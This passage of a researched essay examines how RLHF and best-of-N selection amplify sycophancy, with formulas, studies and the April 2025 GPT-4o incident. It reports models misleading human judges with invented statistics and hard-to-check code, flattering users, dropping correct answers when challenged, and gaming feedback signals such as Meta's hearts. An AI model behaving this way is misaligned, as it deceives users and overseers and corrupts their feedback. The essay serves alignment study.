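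Even when selecting by several criteria preserves variety, it keeps only the answers that rank near the top on at least one of them. Falahati and colleagues also tried two criteria with similar ideals, and the model converged on a compromise between them. In the chatbot example, a second group of judges who preferred warm, correct answers might keep those, but the blunt, correct answer would still disappear because neither group prefers it.

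### Which traits spread

Developers usually want to know what will happen to a particular trait, such as how often answers are false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a general rule. Let g measure the trait in each answer, and let w be the weight that selection gives the answer. Then

change in the average of g = (covariance of g and w) / (average of w).

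The trait spreads when the covariance is positive, meaning that answers with more of the trait tend to have higher weights, and declines when the covariance is negative. Both the covariance and the average are calculated over the model's answers before selection. For RLHF, w is e^(r/β), and for t rounds of picking with very large K it is e^(tr). Shapira and colleagues use β for the strength of optimisation, so their β is the inverse of the penalty strength used here.

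For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the rule becomes

change in share = p(1 − p) × (average w with the trait − average w without it) / (average w),

where p is the trait's share before selection. In the first round of the chatbot example, false answers have a weight of 4.48 and correct ones an average weight of 2.97. The share of false answers therefore rises by 0.05 × 0.95 × 1.51/3.04, or 2.4 percentage points.

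The judges may be rewarding agreement alone, without wanting false answers or knowing which answers are false. False answers spread because this model's false answers happen to be its most agreeable ones. If a different model's agreeable answers were mostly correct, the same judges would make its answers more accurate.

The factor p(1 − p) is small when a trait is rare, so a rare trait spreads slowly at first. In the example, false answers gain 2.4 points in the first round and 6.5 in the eighth. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge, which almost never gives the false answer, is effectively safe from this kind of amplification.

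That holds for weak selection, but strong selection can make up for rarity. Agreeable false answers that start at 5% overtake the warm correct ones after about 8 rounds. If they started at 0.05%, a hundredth of that share, they would still overtake them, but after about 31 rounds. In practice, an answer this rare may drop out by chance if people see only a limited number of samples.

When selection is weak, e^(tr) is close to 1 + tr, so whether a trait spreads depends only on its covariance with the approval score. The trait spreads if answers that have it score higher on average than answers that lack it. With stronger selection, a trait can spread even if answers that have it score lower on average, because e^(tr) gives more and more weight to the highest scores.

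Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are false and that all its correct answers score 1. Nine in ten false answers contain obvious errors and score 0. The rest are very persuasive and score 2. False answers therefore score only 0.2 on average, and one round of picking reduces their share from 20% to 13%. But their share then rises to 18% after two rounds, 34% after three and 79% after five. The judges quickly remove the errors they can recognise, while the persuasive ones become more common. A developer who checked accuracy after the first round would have reason to think the picking was working.

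### Best-of-N and the order of scores

Best-of-N follows the same rule with a different weight. Shapira and colleagues show that it changes a trait's average by N times the covariance between the trait and U^(N−1), where U is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. This weight depends only on the order of the scores, not on the size of the gaps between them.

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are false and always score higher than the correct ones. Best-of-N then returns a correct answer only if all N samples are correct, which has a probability of 0.9^N. The chance of a false answer is therefore 34% with four samples, 81% with 16, and 99.9% with 64.

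Even if the false answers scored only 0.1 more than the correct ones, best-of-16 would still return one 81% of the time, because it always takes the top score. A round of picking by the Bradley-Terry rule with very many samples would raise their share from 10% to just 10.9%. A small but consistent bias in a reward model can therefore do disproportionate damage in best-of-N.

Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of the effect with questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question they collected 128 answers, half endorsing the user's mistake and half correcting it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score.

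They then applied best-of-N to fresh answers from a different model. As N grew, the chosen answers agreed with the user's mistake more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest. The average gap predicted the direction of change in both groups, although strong selection could in principle have reversed that direction.

Reward models did all the scoring in this test, so it supports the claim that scores shape behaviour. It doesn't show where the bias in the scores comes from, which depends on the people who supplied the comparisons. A single average can also mislead. Correct answers scored higher on most questions, but more selection made the model worse on a large minority of questions.

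### The comparison with selective breeding

Pessimists about AI often compare training with natural selection, which shaped humans to reproduce but produced people who use contraception. Some optimists reply that training is more like selective breeding. A breeder decides which animals reproduce and what surroundings they grow up in, much as a developer decides what to reward and which tasks to train on. People bred dogs to live with them, and most dogs are friendly.

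The optimists add that training should work better than breeding. A breeder has to wait for useful mutations, while a developer can adjust all of a model's internal numbers in a chosen direction. A language model can also represent complicated ideas, such as human welfare, that no dog's genes encode.

The covariance rule supports this argument for traits that the breeder can see. If a breeder notices which dogs bite and never breeds from them, those dogs have a low selection weight and biting becomes rarer. Raters can recognise an insult or an answer that ignores the question, so repeated picking should make these rarer too. Developers also have an advantage over natural selection because they can change the criterion when they notice an unwanted trait.

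The comparison doesn't predict whether a trait the breeder can't see will spread or decline, because that depends on which visible traits accompany it. Breeders who chose bulldogs for their flat faces unintentionally produced dogs that struggle to breathe. In the chatbot example, accuracy is the hidden trait, and it declines because the most agreeable answers happen to be false.

Finer control over the model makes it follow the selector's preferences more closely, including preferences that favour a hidden fault. A model that has learned what is good for people may also have learned what they like to hear, and selectors can reward answers that draw on either.

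*An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment* (Mattsson, 2025) describes a small mathematical game that gives the hopeful case some support. Two populations of models play against each other, and each model behaves either as intended or not. If only one of a pair behaves as intended, a judge picks that one, apart from occasional mistakes. Behaviour that wins more often than average spreads. When the judge treats the two populations alike, both come to behave as intended.

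The result changes if the judge strongly favours one population whenever both models behave alike. The other population then wins more often by misbehaving and benefiting from the judge's mistakes than by behaving well, so it ends up misbehaving. This requires an extreme bias, since the disfavoured models' chance of winning when both behave alike must be lower than the judge's error rate. The hopeful result also depends on a judge who can nearly always tell good behaviour from bad, and no such judge is available for hidden traits.

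Mattsson also points out that comparing two correct answers to a mathematics question can't reinforce correctness. It reinforces some other difference between them, such as brevity, clarity or an authoritative tone. Under the covariance rule, correctness has no covariance with the judge's choice because it doesn't vary between the two answers. If answers with an authoritative tone win many such comparisons, that tone may also help a false answer win when the judge can't check the facts.

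A dog's owner usually lives with it for years and has many chances to notice a bad temper, while a rater may see an answer for only a few minutes. The comparison with dog breeding is therefore most reassuring about faults that show quickly, and much less so about advice whose consequences appear months later.

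## What happened when paid raters did the choosing?

In 2022, OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a set of language models trained with RLHF to follow instructions. Human evaluators rated the models' answers more highly after this training, and Anthropic researchers reported a similar improvement that year. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) cites both results as evidence that human feedback improves answers, and notes that developers now use it widely.

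The evaluators' ratings measured approval, which the training also optimized for. Higher ratings therefore show that the search worked, but not how much of the gain was intended quality.

Sharma and colleagues asked five chatbots from 2023, made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, to comment on poems, arguments and solutions to mathematics problems. The comments tended to be more positive when the researchers added that the user liked the text or had written it, and more negative when they added that the user disliked it.

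The chatbots also sometimes switched from a correct answer to a wrong one when a user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A tentative wrong guess from the user lowered accuracy by up to 27%, and GPT-4 was the least affected.

Newer models have replaced all five chatbots. The study also had no comparison group, because the developers of all five had used human feedback. The sycophancy could have come from the raters or from the text the models learned from before any rater saw an answer. To attribute it to the raters, one would have to show that they favour pleasing answers, that reward models learn this preference, and that selection then strengthens it.

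### What the raters preferred

Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had marked the more helpful answer. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a formula that predicts the raters' choices from these features:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₃f₂₃)).

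Each f is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each w is the weight that the raters' choices imply for that feature. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference between the two scores split into 23 parts.

The formula, which uses a short list of features that anyone can read, predicted 71.3% of the raters' choices in pairs that the researchers had held back. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, did only slightly better, at about 72%.

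A match with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors that raters would prefer an answer, though not always the best. Raters were also more likely to prefer truthful answers, and the two features conflicted only when the user was wrong.

No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%, but repeated selection compounds even a small advantage. At 56%, the odds of winning are 1.27 to 1. In the idealised loop described earlier, where people pick from very many samples, the ratio of answers with that advantage to otherwise equal answers grows by a factor of 1.27 each round, and by a factor of about 11 over ten rounds.

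These weights come from correlations, and GPT-4 rather than a person judged the features. Raters might have been responding to something that often accompanies agreement, such as a friendly tone. Sharma and colleagues also compared well-written answers that confirmed a user's mistake with answers that corrected it. People and reward models tended to prefer the truthful answers, but not reliably.

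The second test, which used human judges, also has a weakness. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that its answers came from a model explicitly instructed to deceive. The test shows that people sometimes fall for text written to fool them, which is weaker evidence about the answers raters ordinarily see.

### Confidence and length

Raters can also reward a confident manner. Hosking and Blunsom (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, compared people's overall preference scores with a list of specific faults. The scores reflected most of the faults fairly well but underweighted factual errors.

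Hosking and Blunsom then had language models write answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Assertiveness changed how many factual errors people thought they saw. Asking raters about accuracy instead of overall quality may therefore not fix the problem, because a confident tone distorts those ratings too. Hosking and Blunsom also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback increases assertiveness more than it increases other qualities.

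Length can have a similar effect. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Singhal and colleagues trained a model against a reward model that had learned from votes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. The trained model's answers became longer and worse. Wen and colleagues also cite a study in which people overlooked flaws in wordy answers to programming questions.

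Unwarranted confidence is harder to catch than excessive length because the reader must already know the facts.

### How a preference enters the reward model

Shapira and colleagues worked out when a reward model will learn to favour agreement. They consider a question in which the user states a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. Only a comparison between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can show whether raters prefer agreement.

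Let P be the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing answer in a mixed pair. The mixed-pair bias statistic is

B = the average of log( P / (1 − P) ) over all mixed pairs,

where each answer counts in proportion to how often the model would write it. The logarithm is the inverse of the Bradley-Terry formula, so it turns a winning percentage back into a difference in scores. If the agreeing answer wins 60% of every mixed comparison, B is 0.41. If raters are evenly split, B is zero.

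When people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and the reward model has unlimited data, B equals the reward model's average score for agreeing answers minus its average score for corrections. By the covariance rule described earlier, a positive B therefore means weak selection will make the model agree with false beliefs more often.

The share of wins doesn't determine the sign of B. Suppose 80% of agreeing answers are plausible and beat corrections 65% of the time, while the other 20% are absurd and win 5% of the time. Agreement then wins 53% of mixed comparisons. But the plausible answers contribute 0.8 × 0.62 to B and the absurd ones contribute 0.2 × (−2.94), for a total of −0.09. The reward model would therefore favour correction on average, even though raters chose agreement more often.

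Real preferences may not fit the formula. A rater might prefer answer X to Y and Y to Z, yet prefer Z to X, and no set of scores can represent that. Shapira and colleagues constructed an example with four answers and inconsistent preferences in which B is 0.32 but the average score gap is −0.07.

They also proved a limit on how far such misfits can mislead. The gap in scores is at least

B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)),

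where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting P, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of 2 percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, B must exceed 0.02 / 0.09, or 0.22, before the formula guarantees that the reward model favours agreement. A B of 0.22 corresponds to agreeing answers winning just under 56% of every mixed comparison.

B can be positive both for a user who thinks a policy works and for a user who thinks it fails, because the raters may be rewarding support for whoever is asking. A dataset with equal numbers of questions from both sides would not remove this bias. B can also be positive because some raters share the user's mistake, which is more likely when raters judge answers to their own prompts.

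### What public reward models had learned

In the test described earlier, answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Shapira and colleagues ran the test on three public reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. They took the questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set and instructed a language model to support the user's position in half the answers and to put factual accuracy first in the other half.

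The reward models favoured agreement on a slightly larger share of prompts when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user only suggested an answer. The share was similar for all three models, so the larger ones were no less likely to favour agreement.

The experiment has two weaknesses that could inflate the result. The instruction to support the user may also have made the agreeing answers more encouraging, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have responded to that tone. Some prompts also contain no mistake to correct, such as a printed example that asks for a favourite colour and suggests blue.

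They didn't measure B itself, since that would require people to compare the same answers that the reward models scored. The argument therefore combines two separate observations, that people favoured agreement in one set of choices and that reward models trained on human choices showed a similar preference. The mathematics explains how the first could cause the second, but no experiment here follows one group of raters from their choices to the behaviour of a reward model trained on them.

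### Whether selection amplifies the preference

The evidence for amplification is more direct. In the best-of-N test described earlier, the score gap predicted whether stronger selection would raise or lower sycophancy, even when the answers came from another generator.

Shapira and colleagues also found more sycophancy in a model after RLHF than before it. This agrees with the best-of-N result but adds little evidence for it, because they compared only one pair of models.

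Sharma and colleagues had found more mixed results with the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. When they optimised answers against it, by best-of-N and by reinforcement learning, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. This is consistent with the covariance rule, because the reward model's score depends on many features at once. Flattering comments on a poem may go with high scores even if giving in to the user on a factual question does not.

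They also gave the same reward model a conversation in which the user explicitly asked for truthful answers. Best-of-N chose more truthful answers with the resulting scores than with the ordinary ones. The reward model could evidently distinguish truthful answers from sycophantic ones to some extent, but its ordinary scores gave that difference less weight than other qualities.

### Approval without correctness

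These results don't show whether people would notice the decline. If they did, they could reject the bad answers, and the next reward model would learn from the rejections. Wen and colleagues tested whether people notice by having them judge answers a model gave before and after RLHF, on tasks with known solutions.

In the reading task, Llama 2 received a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), chose one of two answers and argued for its choice. In the programming task, Deepseek-Coder wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of its tests, an average of 34. Both models had 7 billion parameters.

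The researchers used two reward models for reading. One was trained to imitate people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests.

The paid raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. They judged answers to 250 questions per task and earned more for correct judgements. They had three minutes for each reading answer and ten minutes for each program, and didn't know which version of the model had written what they were judging.

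| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Judges' error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after RLHF | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise of about 24 points for reading and 18 for programming can't come from a change in which questions it failed. With the task-specific reward model, the judges did worse than chance.

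The judges weren't careless. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model, and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540 before). Error rates rose for 71 to 90% of judges, depending on the task and reward model, so a few gullible judges can't explain the result.

The judges' comments and the models' answers suggest how the models fooled them. Before RLHF, the reading model often argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, or invented evidence that made no sense. Afterwards, it invented plausible statistics and kept its argument consistent. After RLHF, the programming model wrote more complicated code and fewer small, separately named functions. Judges who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, which were usually simple, and incorrect programs often passed them all. One such program passed only 26.8%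 of the full test set. The pre-RLHF model's program passed 58.3%, but the judges easily found its error because the code was clearer.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness alone and had people judge answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose much less than it had with the other rewards. The same kind of reinforcement learning did far less harm with an accurate reward, so the damage came from what the other rewards measured.

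### Objections to the experiment

The judges had three minutes for a passage of 5,000 tokens, which an adult reading at an ordinary speed would need about 15 minutes to read once. They had to skim, search for a quotation or trust the argument. Wen and colleagues say that many people who give feedback in practice spend even less time, perhaps a minute. That makes the limit realistic for casual ratings, but the study didn't vary it, so we can't tell how much of the effect would remain if the judges had an hour.

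A model with 7 billion parameters was small even in 2024. A larger one would get fewer questions wrong, but it could also defend its wrong answers better. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

The reward for programming seems easy to cheat, because a program could fail 32 of 34 tests and still earn full marks. The researchers chose this crude reward to replace human judgement after watching how people judged programs. In a trial, judges also tested programs crudely, writing an average of 2.4 tests for each and avoiding complicated inputs. The two-test reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the judges' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between one judge and another (0.63) and higher than that of true correctness (0.49).

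In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) raised a more damaging objection. They had set out to build on the original study, but when they examined its code, they found that the reading model was given only about the first 482 tokens of each passage during training. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given none of the passage.

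Under these conditions, the reward could favour a correct answer only by accident, because neither the model nor the reward model could determine which answer was right. Selection could act only on how persuasive the argument was. Chandna and colleagues found that their retrained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

Researchers later repeated the training with the general reward model, but replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts. They also gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original study.

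When they removed the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy was barely better than guessing, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. This counts against their claim that the missing text entirely explains the original failure. The text clearly mattered a lot in learning to answer correctly, but the change of model or the reasoning step also seems to have made a difference. They tested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study, so we don't know whether people would have found the new model's remaining errors more convincing.

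A second version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say developers commonly shorten texts in this kind of training, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. The second argument is only partly convincing, because the human judges in their experiment had the passage and could search it.

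For programming, the critics found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short, and that the limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. But they would be "somewhat surprised" if these flaws explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore the stronger of the two, though its reward didn't come from a model of raters' preferences.

The critique doesn't overturn the finding that people accepted more wrong answers after the training. It weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this result, since a careful developer would give the model and its judge the relevant text. With that text, giving correct answers was apparently the easiest way to earn a high score. The danger is greatest where neither a rater nor a reward model can check the answer, and where it may also be impossible to add the missing information. Chandna and colleagues accept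 that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in products trained on user feedback.

### Which stage of training is responsible

Chatbot training starts with pretraining, which teaches a base model to predict text from the internet and other sources. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on example conversations. Preference training, by RLHF or a related method, comes after both and uses comparisons between answers. If sycophancy is already present in the base model, raters can't have created it, though they may have strengthened it.

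Studies disagree about whether language models are sycophantic before fine-tuning, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues show in their review, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026). In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large base models already agreed with users' opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor reduced this. A year later, a researcher writing as nostalgebraist ran the same kind of test on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in Google's larger PaLM base models, and more of it after instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning.

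The 2026 studies are just as divided. Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced an internal pattern linked to sycophancy back to early in OLMo 3's pretraining. Genadi and colleagues found that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned about half their answers when challenged. But Gupta and colleagues concluded that base models barely give way, and Blank and colleagues found that giving way increases mainly during preference training.

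Part of the trouble is that researchers measure sycophancy in different ways. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*. They add that the research doesn't examine whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic, although flattery depends on how someone receives it.

Yao and colleagues argue that the share of answers that change mixes two quantities, which they call the gap and the push. The gap is the model's initial lead for its own answer, log(p/q), where p is the probability of that answer and q is the probability of the answer that the user suggests. The push is the amount by which a user's claim reduces that lead.

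Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the user's suggestion 10%, a gap of 2.08 in log probability. After the user speaks, the probabilities are 50% and 30%. The gap has shrunk by 1.57 to 0.51, but the model's answer stays the same. Another model might start at 40% and 20%, a gap of only 0.69, and the same shift would change its answer. Counting changed answers would make the first model look more resistant, although the user influenced both equally. Post-training, meaning all training after pretraining, tends to make models more certain, so it can hide their susceptibility in this way.

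The researchers measured both quantities on multiple-choice questions, using 13 versions of 7-to-8-billion-parameter open models from five families. They found two kinds of behaviour with different origins.

Every base model already deferred to claims in the question. An opinion attributed to a professor influenced the models more than one attributed to someone described as unreliable, and the order of the sources by influence was the same before and after post-training. One would expect this from a model that has learned from human writing, where a professor's statement about their own subject is usually better evidence than a stranger's guess.

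When a user objected in conversation without offering a reason or another answer, base models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained version gave way more often than its base model, however certain it had been. When the objection named another answer, most post-trained models abandoned answers they had been confident in about as often as answers they had been less sure of. If a model had been treating the objection as evidence, it should have changed its answer less often when it was more certain.

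Some of the post-trained versions had been through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. Raters' comparisons therefore can't be the only cause of giving way, and the example conversations probably start it. This is compatible with the finding by Blank and colleagues that giving way grows most during preference training.

These results may not apply to the largest current models, or to flattering comments on a user's work, which multiple-choice questions can't measure. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues as evidence that sycophancy can persist in frontier systems, but its persistence alone doesn't show which stage produced it. In the open models, raters are a plausible cause of the tendency to drop a correct answer when a user objects. A developer who corrected every biased comparison would probably still have a model that gives too much weight to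 a professor's wrong answer.

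## What happened when users did the choosing?

Users judge answers to their own questions, whereas paid raters usually judge answers to other people's questions and follow written instructions. Users can press a thumb or a heart, but much of their feedback comes from actions that aren't meant as ratings, such as asking for another answer, continuing the conversation or leaving. Developers can collect these signals at almost no cost. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue from their work at Meta that the signals are also more authentic, because raters who follow a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of the people who use the product.

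*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways user feedback can mislead. Users may reward answers that support their own biases. They rate advice before they see its results. They often can't see what a chatbot did on their behalf, such as whether it completed a booking. A few may reward harmful answers on purpose.

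A model also has more information about a user than about a paid rater. It usually receives nothing that identifies the rater who will judge its answer, so training can only teach it what pleases raters on average. But a user's messages may reveal their opinions, mood and trust in the chatbot, so a model can learn to treat each kind of user differently.

### The author-coupling conjecture

Raters may favour answers that agree with a false belief because they want to support the person asking or because they hold the belief themselves. When people judge answers to their own questions, any mistake in the question is their own, so the second reason applies. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that this arrangement, which they call author-coupled labelling, produces more sycophantic reward models and chatbots than independent raters would.

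Suppose people who hold a false belief pick the answer that agrees with it 80% of the time, and everyone else picks that answer 45% of the time. If a fifth of independent raters hold the belief, the group picks that answer 52% of the time, and the bias statistic B described earlier is 0.08. If only the people who asked the question judge the answers, and they all hold the belief, they pick it 80% of the time and B is 1.39.

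Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture. The nearest evidence comes from Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026). In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they had a language model grade how far each answer in three public datasets went along with the user, then checked whether people had preferred the more agreeable answers. In the Chatbot Arena dataset, the site's own users compared the answers. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Community Alignment drew its raters from five countries to study differences in values.

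The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the more agreeable answer was preferred, minus the share in which the less agreeable one was. The second row is calculated from the published shares.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap over all comparisons (points) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Wins for the more agreeable answer when the two differed | 59% | 59% | 52% |
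| Gap on valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap on contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Gap on false moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, Arena users favoured agreement no more than the crowdworkers did, but they favoured it far more when the user had made a false claim about morals or relationships, where one might expect people to mind contradiction most. That fits the conjecture, but it is one category among many, and the datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions.

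It isn't clear that HH-RLHF had independent raters. Williams and colleagues describe its crowdworkers as talking to the models. If so, they too were judging answers to their own messages. A direct test would have both the people who asked the questions and a group of strangers judge the same pairs of answers, so that any difference in B would come from who was judging.

### Selecting for long conversations and for hearts

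Chai is an app on which people talk to chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. Its developers reported one of the first large trials of selection by users' behaviour in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). They trained a small reward model on past conversations to predict, for example, whether a user would reply again. For each reply, the chatbot then generated four candidates and sent the one the reward model scored highest (best-of-N, with N = 4).

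With enough training data, this selection lengthened the average conversation by about 50%, and by 70% at best. In a separate thirty-day experiment, Irvine and colleagues compared three signals. The figures are changes relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
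| The user doesn't ask for a different answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The signal that lengthened conversations most led the fewest users to return, so conversation length was a poor proxy even for the company's own commercial goal. Reward models that predicted users' explicit ratings lengthened conversations by at most about 10%, much less than those that predicted whether the conversation would continue. About 84% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars, and a reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length.

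All these figures measure use. Someone may still be active after thirty days because the conversations help, or because they are lonely and find it hard to stop, and both count as success when the measure is retention. The paper also has placeholders where some results should be, so its smaller comparisons need caution.

Han and colleagues trained on a different signal, the heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to an answer. Users do this for only about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, including 100,000 answers with hearts, and added its score to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then made three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight given to the new score, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

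| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 messages | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The farewells are a case of over-optimisation. Users often gave a heart to end a conversation on a friendly note, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. By the covariance rule described earlier, selecting for hearts should make farewells more common, and it did. The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without hearts.

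Hearts carried little information about accuracy. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals, because people rarely give a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Safety scores fell in both versions. The version that raised hearts by 28% lost 16% of its helpfulness score, though Han and colleagues describe that rise as compatible with maintaining helpfulness and safety. Their claim better fits the version with the lower weight, which they prefer.

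They had chosen hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in the second week. But people who already like a chatbot probably do both, so this correlation doesn't show that getting users to give more hearts would make them more likely to return.

Chai's signal favoured answers that kept people talking, while Meta's favoured answers that ended the conversation. Neither product's users had asked for longer chats or more goodbyes. These changes resulted from the developers' choice of which user actions to count.

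### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Meta's researchers varied one weight and could see the side effects grow, whereas OpenAI combined user feedback with several other changes and recognised the side effects only after launch.

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and completed the release the next day. By Sunday its staff could see that something was wrong with the model's behaviour. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

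In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how ChatGPT handles what it remembers about users, and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

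Changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose honest answers lead flattering ones by 0.4 points in the total reward, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.15. Honest answers stay ahead by 0.25 after any one change and by 0.1 after any two. With all three, flattering answers lead by 0.05, so training favours flattery.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests of the model looked good, and so did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests that OpenAI required before deployment measured sycophancy. The company launched the model despite the testers' concerns because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

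Users' approval had therefore been part of the reward during training and had also decided the launch. If users' ratings favour flattery, an A/B test based on their approval will favour it too, so the test could not independently check the new signal. The expert testers could, because they judged the model against OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy.

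OpenAI stated as fact that it had added the thumbs signal, that the test users liked the model, and that it launched the model despite some testers' doubts. It was more cautious about the cause, and its "early assessment" was that each of the changes may have played a part. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. Neither account reports a training run without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much of the change came from users' ratings.

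OpenAI also said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since found a broad effect in a related setting. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. They tested written profiles, not ChatGPT's memory, so the result supports OpenAI's suspicion but doesn't explain the April update.

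Other recent evidence counts against blaming users' preferences for sycophancy in general. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three families of open models through training. Before any preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. The study did not measure how users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings affected GPT-4o, but its results fit OpenAI's account that another reward had been restraining an existing tendency.

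Yang and colleagues add that blaming users' preferences shifts responsibility from developers to users, although developers choose the training data and gain from the extra engagement. With GPT-4o, OpenAI decided how much weight to give users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI then changed its rules so that behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even when the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the deployment process, give hands-on testing more weight, consider an early trial phase for volunteers, and announce even small updates.

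### Do users prefer sycophantic assistants?

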